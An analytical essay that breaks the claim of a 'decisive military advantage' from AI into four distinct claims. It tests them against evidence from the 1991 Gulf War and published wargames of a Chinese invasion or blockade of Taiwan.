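# What a "decisive military advantage" from AI would concretely mean

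## Four claims behind the phrase "decisive military advantage"

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "decisive military advantage" for the superiority a state would gain by building a sufficiently capable AI system before its rivals, but the phrase has no settled meaning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI researcher at OpenAI, gave an often-cited version in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024): "Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage."

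A reader could take that sentence in four ways, and the same chapter has passages to support each. The first is that the leader's armed forces would beat another country's in an ordinary war, which fits the chapter's comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. The second is that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fired them, which fits the claim that superintelligence could take out a nuclear deterrent. The third is that rivals would give way to the leader's demands without a fight, which fits the hope that the United States would use its lead to enforce safety norms abroad. The fourth is that the leader would rule everyone else permanently, which fits the fear that a dictator could lock in his power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an even vaguer statement, President Donald Trump's slogan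 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The four claims are conventional victory, a disarming strike, coercion without war, and permanent dominance. They require very different capabilities, so good evidence for one may not support another.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them at nearly all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider AGI too vague to guide policy because AI develops unevenly. A system might automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes, for example. They prefer to watch for specific abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattack and fully autonomous AI research. That seems better for military questions, since a system could be dangerous in one domain long before anyone agreed to call it general. Croxton (2026), in *'Super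 Intelligence'*, covers Trump's decision to relabel all AI "Super intelligence", which is not what the term originally meant.

### A test for each claim

Conventional victory means defeating an opponent's non-nuclear forces well enough to take or hold what the war is about. In a war over an island, the winner is whoever holds the island at the end, regardless of how many ships and aircraft each side lost.

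A disarming strike is an attack that leaves a nuclear-armed rival unable to retaliate with damage the attacker would find unacceptable. It is a form of counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's weapons and command rather than its cities. The obstacle is the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. States secure that ability with missile submarines, mobile launchers and hardened silos. A state that trusts its weapons to survive has less reason to fire them early. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave priority to highly survivable weapons.

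This test depends on how many weapons survive, not on the share destroyed. A strike that destroys 99 per cent of a 300-warhead arsenal leaves three warheads. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might prevail in an all-out war with China and still be unwilling to risk losing one major city. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) write that expected harm must fall below an unacceptable level, and they doubt that the many technical requirements for this would all be met.

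A game-theoretic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives the choice a simple mathematical form. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, I the fixed cost of acting, and V the value of success. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0. It therefore gains from striking only if V exceeds

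V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is negligible, a strike with even odds of success is justified only if the gain from success is at least as large as D, the loss from a nuclear war. The gain must be at least a ninth of D if the chance of success is 90 per cent, and about a hundredth if it is 99 per cent. Even a ninth is a lot, since D may be the loss of most of a country's cities. The formula treats the strike as either a complete success or a complete failure, and it assumes that waiting is safe. A leader who believes that the rival is about to attack anyway would accept worse odds.

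Coercion without war means getting a rival to comply by threat alone. Strategists divide such threats into deterrence, which aims to prevent an action such as an invasion, and compellence, which aims to change what a rival is already doing, for example by making it withdraw its troops. Compellence is generally harder because the target has to reverse itself in public, whereas a government that bows to deterrence can say it never planned to act. Coercion succeeds if the rival behaves differently than it would have without the threat. This is easier to observe for compellence, because when deterrence appears to work, the rival may never have wanted to attack.

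Permanent dominance is one actor's control over all others, which none of them can later overturn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" mostly fits this claim. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the term more loosely, for a position of unrivalled dominance in which competitors are "greatly militarily outmatched". Taken alone, the second half of that description would also fit many wars that did not give the winner control of the world.

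| Claim | Forces that must lose | Nuclear retaliation left | Who must comply | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional victory | The opponent's non-nuclear forces, where the war takes place | Possibly all of it | Nobody; force settles the matter | Long enough to take or hold what the war is about |
| Disarming strike | The rival's nuclear forces, or the command system that would fire them | Less than the attacker finds unacceptable | Nobody | Until the danger of retaliation has passed |
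| Coercion without war | None | Possibly all of it | The threatened state | As long as the demand requires |
| Permanent dominance | Those of every state that resists | Less than the dominant actor finds unacceptable, from all rivals together | Every other state | Indefinitely |

### How the claims relate

A state that can win a conventional war cannot necessarily carry out a disarming strike, one that destroys its enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An army can lose every battle while its country's missile submarines stay safely at sea. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects this to hold even against a state with military AGI. He argues that nuclear weapons will still deter challenges to the core interests of the states that have them, because the weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier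 to launch than to intercept, and a single one that gets through may do intolerable damage. His conclusion depends on those premises, which believers in an AI-enabled disarming strike expect to change. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts are divided. Some fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

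An attacker can still win a conventional war against a nuclear-armed state whose deterrent survives, but only if the loser would rather give up what is at stake than fight a nuclear war over it. What the loser would give up depends on its leaders, and the attacker has to guess.

A state that has lost its nuclear weapons can still resist occupation and control, because it has an army, a police force, a population, and probably engineers who know how to build warheads. An attacker that wants its territory must also win a conventional war, and one that wants to govern it needs more than that. Weisiger observes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a shortage of military capacity. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, so even a reliable nuclear monopoly might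 not settle everyday disputes. In Afghanistan and Iraq, however, the United States limited its own violence, so those cases are weaker evidence about a government that would not.

Coercion is even less closely tied to superiority. In Katzke and Futerman's example, China would lose an all-out war with the United States, yet the prospect of one destroyed American city is enough to deter the United States from starting it. Superiority also doesn't guarantee that coercion will work, because the target has to believe both that the threat is real and that compliance will bring safety. Patell and Guest examine the second belief in a related setting, where the United States tries to reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that a promise may not bind a state that later becomes vastly stronger, because the old costs of breaking its word would then look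 trivial. A coercer would face the same problem. A government that expects to lose its independence whether or not it gives in has little reason to give in. And one that expects the advantage to be temporary, as Patell and Guest think rivals might, can try to stall until it catches up.

Permanent dominance is the most demanding of the four. Nine states have nuclear weapons. To achieve permanent dominance, an American government would have to neutralise the deterrents of the other eight, including its allies Britain and France, by attack, by missile defence or by getting them to surrender their weapons. Then it would have to stop all of them from rebuilding and every other state from starting. That enforcement would extend to AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes a winner that uses threats or force to shut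 down all other AI programmes. The arrangement would also have to survive successions, coups and changes of policy at home, and the paper notes that it is unclear whether the winning state could remain stable internally.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

The main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that states should deter one another's bids for AI supremacy by threatening to sabotage the AI projects involved. The paper describes two levels of advantage that states would fear a rival gaining. Subnuclear dominance would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. Strategic monopoly would also overturn the nuclear balance, and could leave rivals subject to one state's will.

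Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate subnuclear dominance with next-generation drones, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices (which disable electronics), and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. This tier covers conventional victory. The word "subdue" also suggests coercion, but the definition leaves open whether an outmatched adversary would comply, and a nuclear-armed one has a strong reason to think it need not. The tier does not include a disarming strike or permanent dominance. The cyberweapon is an awkward example because a nuclear state that suddenly lost its power and water might well think its survival was at stake and use its nuclear weapons, which the cyberattack would have left intact.

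Their examples for strategic monopoly include sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose submarines, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, and a missile defence that eliminates the ability to strike back. These are means to a disarming strike, or to blocking the retaliation after one. But the definition also includes "complete dominance and control", which covers coercion and much of permanent dominance, and the authors don't explain how a state that had disarmed its rivals would make them obey. They also leave the duration open, saying elsewhere that a first mover's advantage might persist for years or indefinitely.

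An advantage could also fall between the two tiers. A state might become able to disarm North Korea, which has a small arsenal, while Russia's deterrent remained intact. That would be more than subnuclear dominance but far less than a monopoly.

### From a lead in AI to a political result

The four claims describe outcomes in the world, but the race that prompts them is about AI. Three kinds of advantage are easy to confuse. An advantage in AI means better models or more computing power to run them. An advantage in fielded forces means having weapons, software and trained units in service that outperform the opponent's. A political result is a change that follows, such as territory changing hands or a government backing down.

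Amadori and colleagues describe how believers in what they call the "dominance doctrine" connect these claims. They expect AI that automates AI research to turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. The leader would then use its AI to produce new weapons, neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself, and maintain an order that others cannot challenge.

Whether the AI lead would last long enough is already disputed. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead over China at two to three months and argues that no single AI threshold makes an advantage decisive. If research automation does compound, past gaps are a poor guide to future ones. The dispute is central to Katzke and Futerman's analysis, in which superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it both brings an extremely rapid leap in military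 capability and undermines nuclear deterrents. If the gains came gradually, rivals could build their own systems to keep up, or interfere with the leader's project before it was finished.

A country with a secure lead in AI still has to turn it into military equipment. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* contrasts the gap of some three to seven months between American and Chinese models with the years that armed forces need to absorb AI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used it systematically in the Second. They add that a superintelligence might design a comprehensive missile defence, but how fast a country could build it could still depend on its existing industry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a similar sceptical view, that military strength depends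 mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and that robotics is advancing too slowly for AI to produce them quickly.

Cyberattack is the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Mitre's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), distinguishes the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon" from a slower shift in the balance of power as militaries adopt AGI at scale. His example of a wonder weapon is a capability that exploits enemy networks well enough to allow a "splendid first cyber strike". The industrial objections have little force against such a weapon, but Weisiger objects that an AGI would have no reliable way into systems with no connection to outside networks.

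Some arguments omit the middle stage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff because the loser of the AGI race has no credible second strike. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the first state to attain AGI dominates the other in every domain. But a rival's submarines are still at sea when the AI system is finished, and the rival keeps its second strike until a fielded weapon or working cyberattack removes it.

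Political effects, however, can begin long before any weapons are deployed. A rival can react to an AI lead, or to a rumour of one, and it may not react by giving in. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

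## The Gulf War of 1991: winning a conventional war

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and early the next year a coalition led by the United States drove its army out. Aschenbrenner uses the war to illustrate how much advantage a lead of a few decades in military technology gives. The coalition won a clear conventional victory and lost very few people. Collins (1992), in *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning*, called it a "decisive military victory". Analysts disagree about how much technology contributed to that victory.

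### Forces, course and losses

The Coalition had about 795,000 troops, of whom 540,000 were American. During the war, the US command estimated the Iraqi force at 547,000, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, later put it at 200,000 to 220,000 on the eve of the ground war. If the survey is right, the Coalition had more than three times as many troops in the theatre, so technology did not have to make up for a shortage of soldiers.

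The air campaign began on 17 January and lasted 43 days, and the main ground offensive took up the last 100 hours. According to *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, aircraft flew about 40,000 sorties against ground targets and 50,000 in support. The United States dropped 85 per cent as much bomb tonnage per day as it had averaged against Germany and Japan in the Second World War. The bombing shut down Iraq's national electricity grid, damaged up to 80 per cent of its oil-refining capacity and left it with about 40 per cent of its air force. The hunt for mobile Scud missile launchers produced no confirmed kills.

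Bombing weakened the Iraqi army without destroying it. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) estimates that Iraq lost about 48 per cent of its tanks and 30 per cent of its armoured troop carriers to air attack. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived to face the ground attack, whereas the entire German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 in July 1944.

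The ground offensive began on 24 February. US Marines broke through the Iraqi line near the coast while two army corps swung around its western end. Iraqi conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Republican Guard and some regular armoured divisions fought. In about 41 hours the US VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and 1,224 troop carriers. It lost 47 dead and at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

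The Coalition lost about 240 dead, or fewer than one soldier in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a famously one-sided victory. American Heritage puts American losses at 147 killed in action and 467 wounded. Even the most accurate published forecast had overestimated casualties by a factor of three, and most had overestimated them by a factor of more than ten. No reliable count of the Iraqi dead exists.

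### What the technology did

Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, received much of the credit. Iraq did not shoot down or damage any F-117 stealth fighters. But the F-117 flew only at night and at medium altitude, where every type of aircraft was safest. GAO calculates that any other type of aircraft flying the same number of missions would most likely have had no losses either. It also estimates that a planned F-117 strike had a 41 to 60 per cent chance of hitting its target, compared with the 80 per cent hit rate that the Defense Department reported for the bombs dropped.

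Guided weapons made up only 8 per cent of the munitions used. The maker of the most advanced laser-guided bomb advertised "one target, one bomb", but in GAO's sample the average target received four. The Air Force and its supporters thought GAO's verdict unfair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* objected that GAO had left the impression that stealth and precision weapons did no better than older, cheaper ones. The Air Force's favourite example was Baghdad's nuclear research centre. According to GAO, 56 conventional F-16s attacked it with unguided bombs on the third day. The Air Force called that raid a failure and a later F-117 mission a major success. The two sides disagree less than it sounds, because GAO accepts that small targets such as bunkers and bridges took far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones, and mainly doubts the stronger claims made for the whole campaign.

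Suppressing Iraq's air defences helped every Coalition aircraft. In the first five days, Iraq shot down or damaged an average of 6.2 Coalition aircraft a day. The average then fell to about 1.5, because jamming and attacks on radars had crippled the radar-guided missiles and because commanders had banned most low-level attacks. Guns and portable heat-seeking missiles kept low altitudes dangerous until the end of the war. But flying higher made targets harder to hit, because cloud, smoke and dust hid them and interfered with laser guidance.

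On the ground, thermal sights let American tank crews see the heat of a vehicle through darkness or blowing sand. Satellite navigation helped divisions cross a desert with few landmarks and arrive west of the main Iraqi defences. Biddle doubts that this flanking movement explains the low losses, because VII Corps then attacked the Republican Guard head-on, from the direction the Guard expected.

### The battle of 73 Easting

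The best-documented of these battles took place on 26 February near a map line called 73 Easting. Three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, with 68 armoured vehicles between them, ran into a larger Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men killed or wounded. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

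The Iraqis did fight. They fired on the Americans at close range and counterattacked after dark, and a battalion within earshot that had time to escape stayed and fought. But they fought badly. The Guard had piled sand around its vehicles on a flat plain instead of digging them into the ground as Western armies do. The mounds showed the Americans where to aim and did not stop tank rounds. Iraqi artillery gave almost no help.

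The Iraqis' worst mistake was failing to warn their troops of the attack. Their observation posts sent no message before the Americans overran them, and nobody treated the silence as a warning. After weeks of bombing, crews had also learned to stay out of their tanks, so many took the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters. In one sector, the Americans saw no return fire for 18 minutes.

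The American troops were very good. They kept formation through the storm and hit with 85 per cent of their shots (182 of 215). Defense Media Network calls the Gulf War the first American conflict for which the country had kept a large standing force trained and equipped for the opening battles, mostly because it had been preparing to fight the Soviet Union. The Coalition also had nearly six months to train and prepare in the region.

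### Biddle's simulations

The US military and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Defense Department, reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle. This let researchers refight it in an army combat simulation called Janus while changing one or two things at a time. Biddle reports these cases:

| Case | American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
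|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Exposed positions, no warning | 2 |
| A | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| B | Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| C | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Exposed positions | About 2 |
| D | Air supremacy only | Exposed positions | 39 |
| E | Air supremacy only | Exposed positions, no warning | 16 |
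| F | Neither | Exposed positions, no warning | 40 |
| G | Both, but with a strung-out formation | Exposed positions, no warning | More than 25 |

In case A, the Americans lose almost 50 more vehicles when both Iraqi mistakes are corrected. Correcting one mistake alone adds about three losses and correcting the other alone adds none, so the combined effect is much larger than the sum of the two. American technology could exploit either mistake on its own. A tank on the surface is visible through a thermal sight from far away, even if its crew is ready, and a well-dug-in tank is easy to destroy if its crew is in a shelter. With both mistakes corrected, the Iraqi tanks sit below ground level with their crews aboard and come up to fire only when the crews see a target. The Americans then have to come close enough to be seen themselves, so the long range of their sights gives them little advantage.

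Technology mattered just as much. In case F the Iraqis make both mistakes and still destroy 40 vehicles, because the attackers have neither thermal sights nor the effects of air supremacy. Case G shows that American skill was important too. Biddle concludes that technology and the difference in skill multiplied each other's effects, and that new weapons mainly widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. He expects new weapons to change wars between equally skilled armies much less.

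The cases support the first conclusion better than the second. None of them pits an error-free defence against an American force with older technology, so they do not show how much the technology would have helped against a skilled enemy. Without it, an attack that took heavy losses might have failed completely. The simulation also treats soldiers as American in quality unless the user adds mistakes, so case A is close to an American-quality unit in Iraqi vehicles. Iraq would have needed far more than better digging to create such a unit. Case A's result also depends on how well the tanks are dug in. When the US Army ran its own version with shallower positions, the outcome was much closer to that of cases B and C.

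### Air power or technology alone

Several analysts rejected this explanation in the journal *International Security*. Biddle (1997), himself a party to the dispute, describes their arguments and answers them at length in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*.

Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill alone would have been enough. He cited the Burqan oil field as evidence for skill, because Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack there without loss. He cited Wadi al-Batin as evidence for technology, because Iraqi tank rounds failed to penetrate American M1 tanks there even at very close range. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. The Iraqis shot terribly at Wadi al-Batin, where at least 76 of their tanks scored between four and eleven hits in total, but they still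 destroyed four M1s by hitting their thinner side or rear armour.

Two other facts suggest that ground technology alone does not explain the outcome. Most Marine tanks were a 1960s model without thermal sights, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the US Army. At the Army's National Training Center in California, units with M1 tanks regularly lost mock battles to a highly skilled opposing force that simulated Soviet-made tanks. The second comparison is imperfect because the opposing force knows the ground and trains there constantly.

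Biddle and Press disagree partly about what needs explaining. Biddle asks why Coalition losses were lower than in any comparable war, while Press asks why the war was so one-sided. Israel in 1967 had a loss rate more than ten times higher and still won. The Coalition, too, might well have retaken Kuwait from a much more competent Iraqi army, but Biddle argues that its losses would have been far higher. That difference still matters, because a government that expects to lose many thousands of soldiers may decide against war.

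Others gave most of the credit to aircraft. Thomas Keaney argued that bombing had left the Iraqis unable to move, reinforce or coordinate. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts wrote that the surviving units were irrelevant to the outcome, and cited prisoners who thought two or three more weeks of bombing would have forced the army to withdraw. They also stressed "situation awareness", or how well each side understood what was happening around it. Biddle points out that the supposedly paralysed Iraqis moved about five divisions into the path of VII Corps after the ground war began. He adds that the Iraqi army had been just as clumsy in its war with Iran, when it faced no serious air threat.

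He cannot show that more bombing would have failed, because the Coalition didn't try it. Some air planners had hoped that bombing alone would get Iraq out of Kuwait, but after 38 days commanders still thought a ground attack was necessary, as GAO notes. In the simulations, when thermal sights are removed and both Iraqi mistakes are left in place, taking away air supremacy raises American losses from 16 vehicles to 40. So air power was probably essential to winning with so few losses, but there is little evidence that it could have won the war alone. Later campaigns didn't settle whether air power could win alone either. *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how Bosnia and Kosovo encouraged the belief that the United States could achieve its aims largely from the air, although local ground forces were fighting in both places.

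### What the victory obtained

The Coalition liberated Kuwait, which was its main aim. Removing Saddam Hussein was not a declared aim, and the war left him in power. GAO found that he could still direct many of his forces immediately after the war, and that large numbers of Republican Guard tanks had escaped across the Euphrates. He ruled until American-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003.

The victory did not secure lasting compliance either. Iraq accepted disarmament as a condition of the ceasefire but then obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, and the United States and Britain bombed it again in December 1998. The 1991 air campaign had not eliminated Iraq's weapons programmes, because planners did not know where many of the sites were. Bombing destroyed 16 of the 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites on their list, but by the end of the campaign they had identified less than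 15 per cent of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities.

### What conventional victory requires

The war suggests a list of requirements. The entries on AI are judgements about what capable software could contribute.

| Requirement | In 1991 | What AI could supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the war zone and time to assemble | Bases in Saudi Arabia and nearly six months | Planning of transport and supply | Allies, ships and aircraft, and an enemy that waits |
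| Enough forces and munitions | 795,000 troops, about 1,600 US combat aircraft and a huge stock of unguided bombs | Better designs and more efficient factories | Production |
| Control of the air | Air supremacy within a week, except at low altitude | Faster detection and jamming of radars, perhaps cyberattack | Production of aircraft and missiles, trained crews |
| Knowledge of where targets are and whether strikes have destroyed them | Good for power stations and refineries, poor for hidden or mobile weapons | Much of the analysis | Sensors in the right places |
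| Weapons that find and hit the enemy first | Thermal sights, guided bombs | Better guidance and design | Production |
| Skilled units that work together | American crews and commanders | Planning and practice, and eventually machines that replace crews | Training |
| Openings to exploit | Exposed tanks and no warning | Quicker exploitation, better deception | The enemy's mistakes |
| Ground forces to take and hold territory | Army and Marine divisions | Control of ground robots | Soldiers, or production of robots |
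| An enemy that will not use nuclear weapons | Iraq had none | Nothing, short of a disarming strike | The enemy's arsenal and how much it has at stake |

Openings differ from the other items because an attacker can win without them if it accepts heavier losses.

AI could most obviously help with finding targets and assessing damage. In 1991 intelligence missed important sites, aircraft sensors often could not identify what they detected, and damage reports arrived too late. Software that analysed images quickly would have eased the last two problems, though it could not have found a facility that no sensor had observed.

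Production is harder to replace. Unguided bombs made up 92 per cent of the munitions, and GAO argues that small numbers of precision weapons could hardly have kept up such continuous attacks. Commanders also rationed the best weapons because of their price. A laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 and an unguided one about $650, and some pilots were told to save guided weapons for valuable targets such as tanks. An AI system that designed a much better missile would have a limited effect on a war if a country could build only a few hundred of them.

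AI could change the 1991 pattern most by improving skill, but it could do so for both sides. An attacker whose software detected every exposed tank and unguarded route would punish mistakes even more severely than the Americans did. But the Iraqi mistakes at 73 Easting were elementary, and a defender would not need the best AI to avoid the errors that kept Coalition losses so low. A much weaker system could warn a commander that his tanks were visible from the air or that an observation post had missed its check-in, though the warning would help only if his troops acted on it.

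That protection would last only as long as hiding and digging in still worked. Biddle accepts that future weapons could overturn his conclusions, which rest on the technology of 1991. Cheap drones that could find a dug-in tank and strike it from above would make a well-prepared position much less useful, and an attacker with enough of them would depend less on the defender's mistakes.

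## A war over Taiwan: conventional victory against a nuclear-armed peer

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States has had no treaty commitment to defend the island since 1980, but the American military treats a Chinese invasion as the main war to prepare for. The United States and China would each face an opponent much stronger than Iraq was in 1991, one with large stocks of modern missiles, its own AI industry and nuclear weapons.

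### The 2023 wargame

The most detailed public study is *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It describes a wargame of an invasion in 2026, played 24 times. Most games covered about three weeks of fighting, in half-week turns. Combat results followed written rules, some based on past campaigns, such as the Normandy landings, and others on published weapons data. The designers judged each game by whether Taiwan kept its political autonomy, regardless of the damage.

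At the start of every war game, Chinese missiles destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours, the Chinese navy surrounded the island, and tens of thousands of troops crossed the strait. The result depended on whether the defenders could sink the landing fleet before China captured ports and airports and got them working.

| Scenario | Result | US combat aircraft lost | US and Japanese ships lost | Chinese combat aircraft lost | Chinese ships lost |
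|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely assumptions (3 games) | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate going against China | 270 | 43 | 155 | 138 |
| Assumptions favouring China (18 or 19 games) | Three clear Chinese defeats, the rest undecided | 484 | 28 | 327 | 113 |
| Assumptions favouring the defenders (2 games) | Two clear Chinese defeats | 200 | 24 | 18 | 129 |
| Taiwan fights alone (1 game) | China takes Taipei after ten weeks | None | None | 240 | 34 |
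| Japan stays neutral and US bombers are ineffective (1 game) | Chinese victory | Only those on Guam and on carriers | 62 | No figure | Two-thirds of the landing fleet |

The losses are averages where there was more than one game. Cancian and colleagues give two different counts of the games that favoured China. Most of the undecided games were going against China when play stopped.

The defenders suffered heavy losses even when they won. The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every game that used the most likely assumptions, and about 90 per cent of the aircraft the defenders lost were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them. Both sides also ran short of weapons. The United States fired all of its roughly 450 long-range anti-ship missiles in the first week. American forces typically used more than 5,000 long-range missiles of all types in three weeks, according to Seth Jones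 of CSIS, quoted in Defense Daily.

### Later games

Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation held a smaller game in January 2023 with a similar result. The invasion failed after two weeks, and China lost 156 warships (Taipei Times, 2023). The German Marshall Fund (2026) describes a war in which China withdraws after several months, but its contributors were given that ending as part of the scenario, so it is not further evidence that an invasion would fail.

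China could also try to cut the island off. For *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham ran 26 war games of a blockade, each covering up to 20 weeks. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) explains that without imports, Taiwan would run out of coal in the ninth week and electricity production would fall to 20 per cent of normal. In one game, American and Taiwanese warships escorted convoys to the island and eventually restored the supply, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. *Lights Out?* concludes that Taiwan could not hold out alone and that a blockade would be costly and risky for China.

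CSIS also ran a game about nuclear weapons, set in 2028. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) reports on 15 runs and finds that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to failing. Three runs ended in an all-out nuclear exchange. In five others, China gained a foothold on Taiwan after nuclear weapons were used (Taipei Times, 2024). The 2023 invasion game left out decisions about nuclear use, so China's many defeats in it show only how the conventional fighting might go.

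### What an AI lead would have to change

The United States and its allies would already win the most likely version of the invasion. For them, AI would have to reduce their losses or make victory more certain if something goes wrong, such as the United States entering the war late. China would need AI to change the outcome.

Cancian and colleagues looked for conditions under which China could win despite American intervention, and found that China had to neutralise both the fighters based in Japan and the long-range bombers. Japanese neutrality would keep the fighters out of the war, but that is a political decision. The bombers are a harder military problem, because they can take off from bases beyond the range of most Chinese missiles, approach from several directions and fire from far away. To counter them, China would need very long-range air-to-air missiles and a complete "kill chain",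 the series of steps from finding a target to guiding a weapon onto it. AI could help with the kill chain, but China would still have to build the missiles and the sensors.

Better American pilots and better stealth fighters made little difference in the games that included them, because few aircraft fought each other in the air. An AI pilot that won every dogfight would make little difference for the same reason. Hardened aircraft shelters might help the defenders more. The designers estimate that 400 of them would cost $2.4 billion, and shelters of this kind reduced aircraft losses in the one game that added them.

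In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale suggests asking what materials a route to dominance needs and how long the AI's owner must control the AI before that route works. The answers differ a lot between targeting, cyberattack, mass production and planning.

### Targeting

The quickest gain might come from new software in existing missiles. The designers expected the United States to have about 3,650 JASSM-ERs, stealthy cruise missiles for attacking land targets, in 2026. They assumed that the missile's infrared seeker could also sometimes hit moving ships, though the public evidence is unclear. When they removed only that ability, China clearly lost one of three games and was losing the other two more slowly. If the existing seekers are good enough, better image recognition could give the United States thousands of extra anti-ship missiles without building any.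 The software would still need testing, and the missiles would need aircraft or satellites to find the fleet.

Getting past a ship's defences matters as much as finding the ship. The designers gave each defensive missile a 70 per cent chance of stopping an incoming one, so two together would stop 91 per cent. With other layers of defence included, about 5.6 per cent of subsonic missiles hit their targets, or about 25 out of 450. But in past wars, 27 per cent of the missiles fired at alert, defended ships hit them. When the designers tried a rate of 25 per cent, the Chinese fleet sank much faster. At that rate, 450 missiles would score about 112 hits, and China had fewer than a hundred large landing ships. So AI would favour Taiwan's defenders if it helped missiles evade defences, and the invasion fleet if it improved interception.

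AI would help China more in finding mobile missile launchers, ships at sea, and aircraft that had moved to civilian airports than in finding air bases, which it can locate without AI. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon agrees that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He thinks the defenders could respond by moving and hiding their weapons if they had time to prepare.

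Even if China knew exactly where the aircraft were, it would have a limited number of missiles. One missile with cluster munitions can destroy several aircraft parked close together, but if they are far enough apart, China needs a missile for each one, and Cancian and colleagues expect that its stock would quickly run out. Targeting software also depends on sensors that survive the war. In the game, both sides immediately began to jam and dazzle each other's satellites, and replacing satellites or building new radars would usually take far longer than updating software.

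### Cyberattack on command systems

The designers had little evidence from past wars about cyberattack, so they gave both sides moderate cyber capabilities. The United States could cut power to some Chinese ports, reducing the troops and supplies they shipped by 20 per cent for one turn, but could not black out eastern China. Aschenbrenner expects much more. His essay series *Situational Awareness* predicts "superhuman hacking" that could cripple much of an adversary's military.

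Two of the assumptions that favoured China suggest what a stronger attack could do. One was that Taiwan's ground forces could not react for four days, and the other was that American forces stayed out of the fighting for two weeks. A cyberattack on command systems could conceivably cause either delay. Both assumptions helped China considerably, but it still did not win any of these games outright. To change the result, an attack might have to keep American bombers out of action for several weeks, or paralyse Taiwan's army until China had working ports. The games did not test failures that severe, so their results do not refute Aschenbrenner's claims about the effects.

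A cyberattack needs little new hardware, but it needs a way into the opponent's systems, which the opponent may notice and close. Fearon does not know whether one side could disable the other's command systems while protecting its own, but he accepts that doing so would greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least for a while. He expects both sides to become more cautious if each could break into the other's networks. A commander who cannot tell whether his systems will work has a reason to avoid complicated operations, and an amphibious invasion is one of the most complicated. The American response would also be complicated, because it would depend on communications across an ocean.

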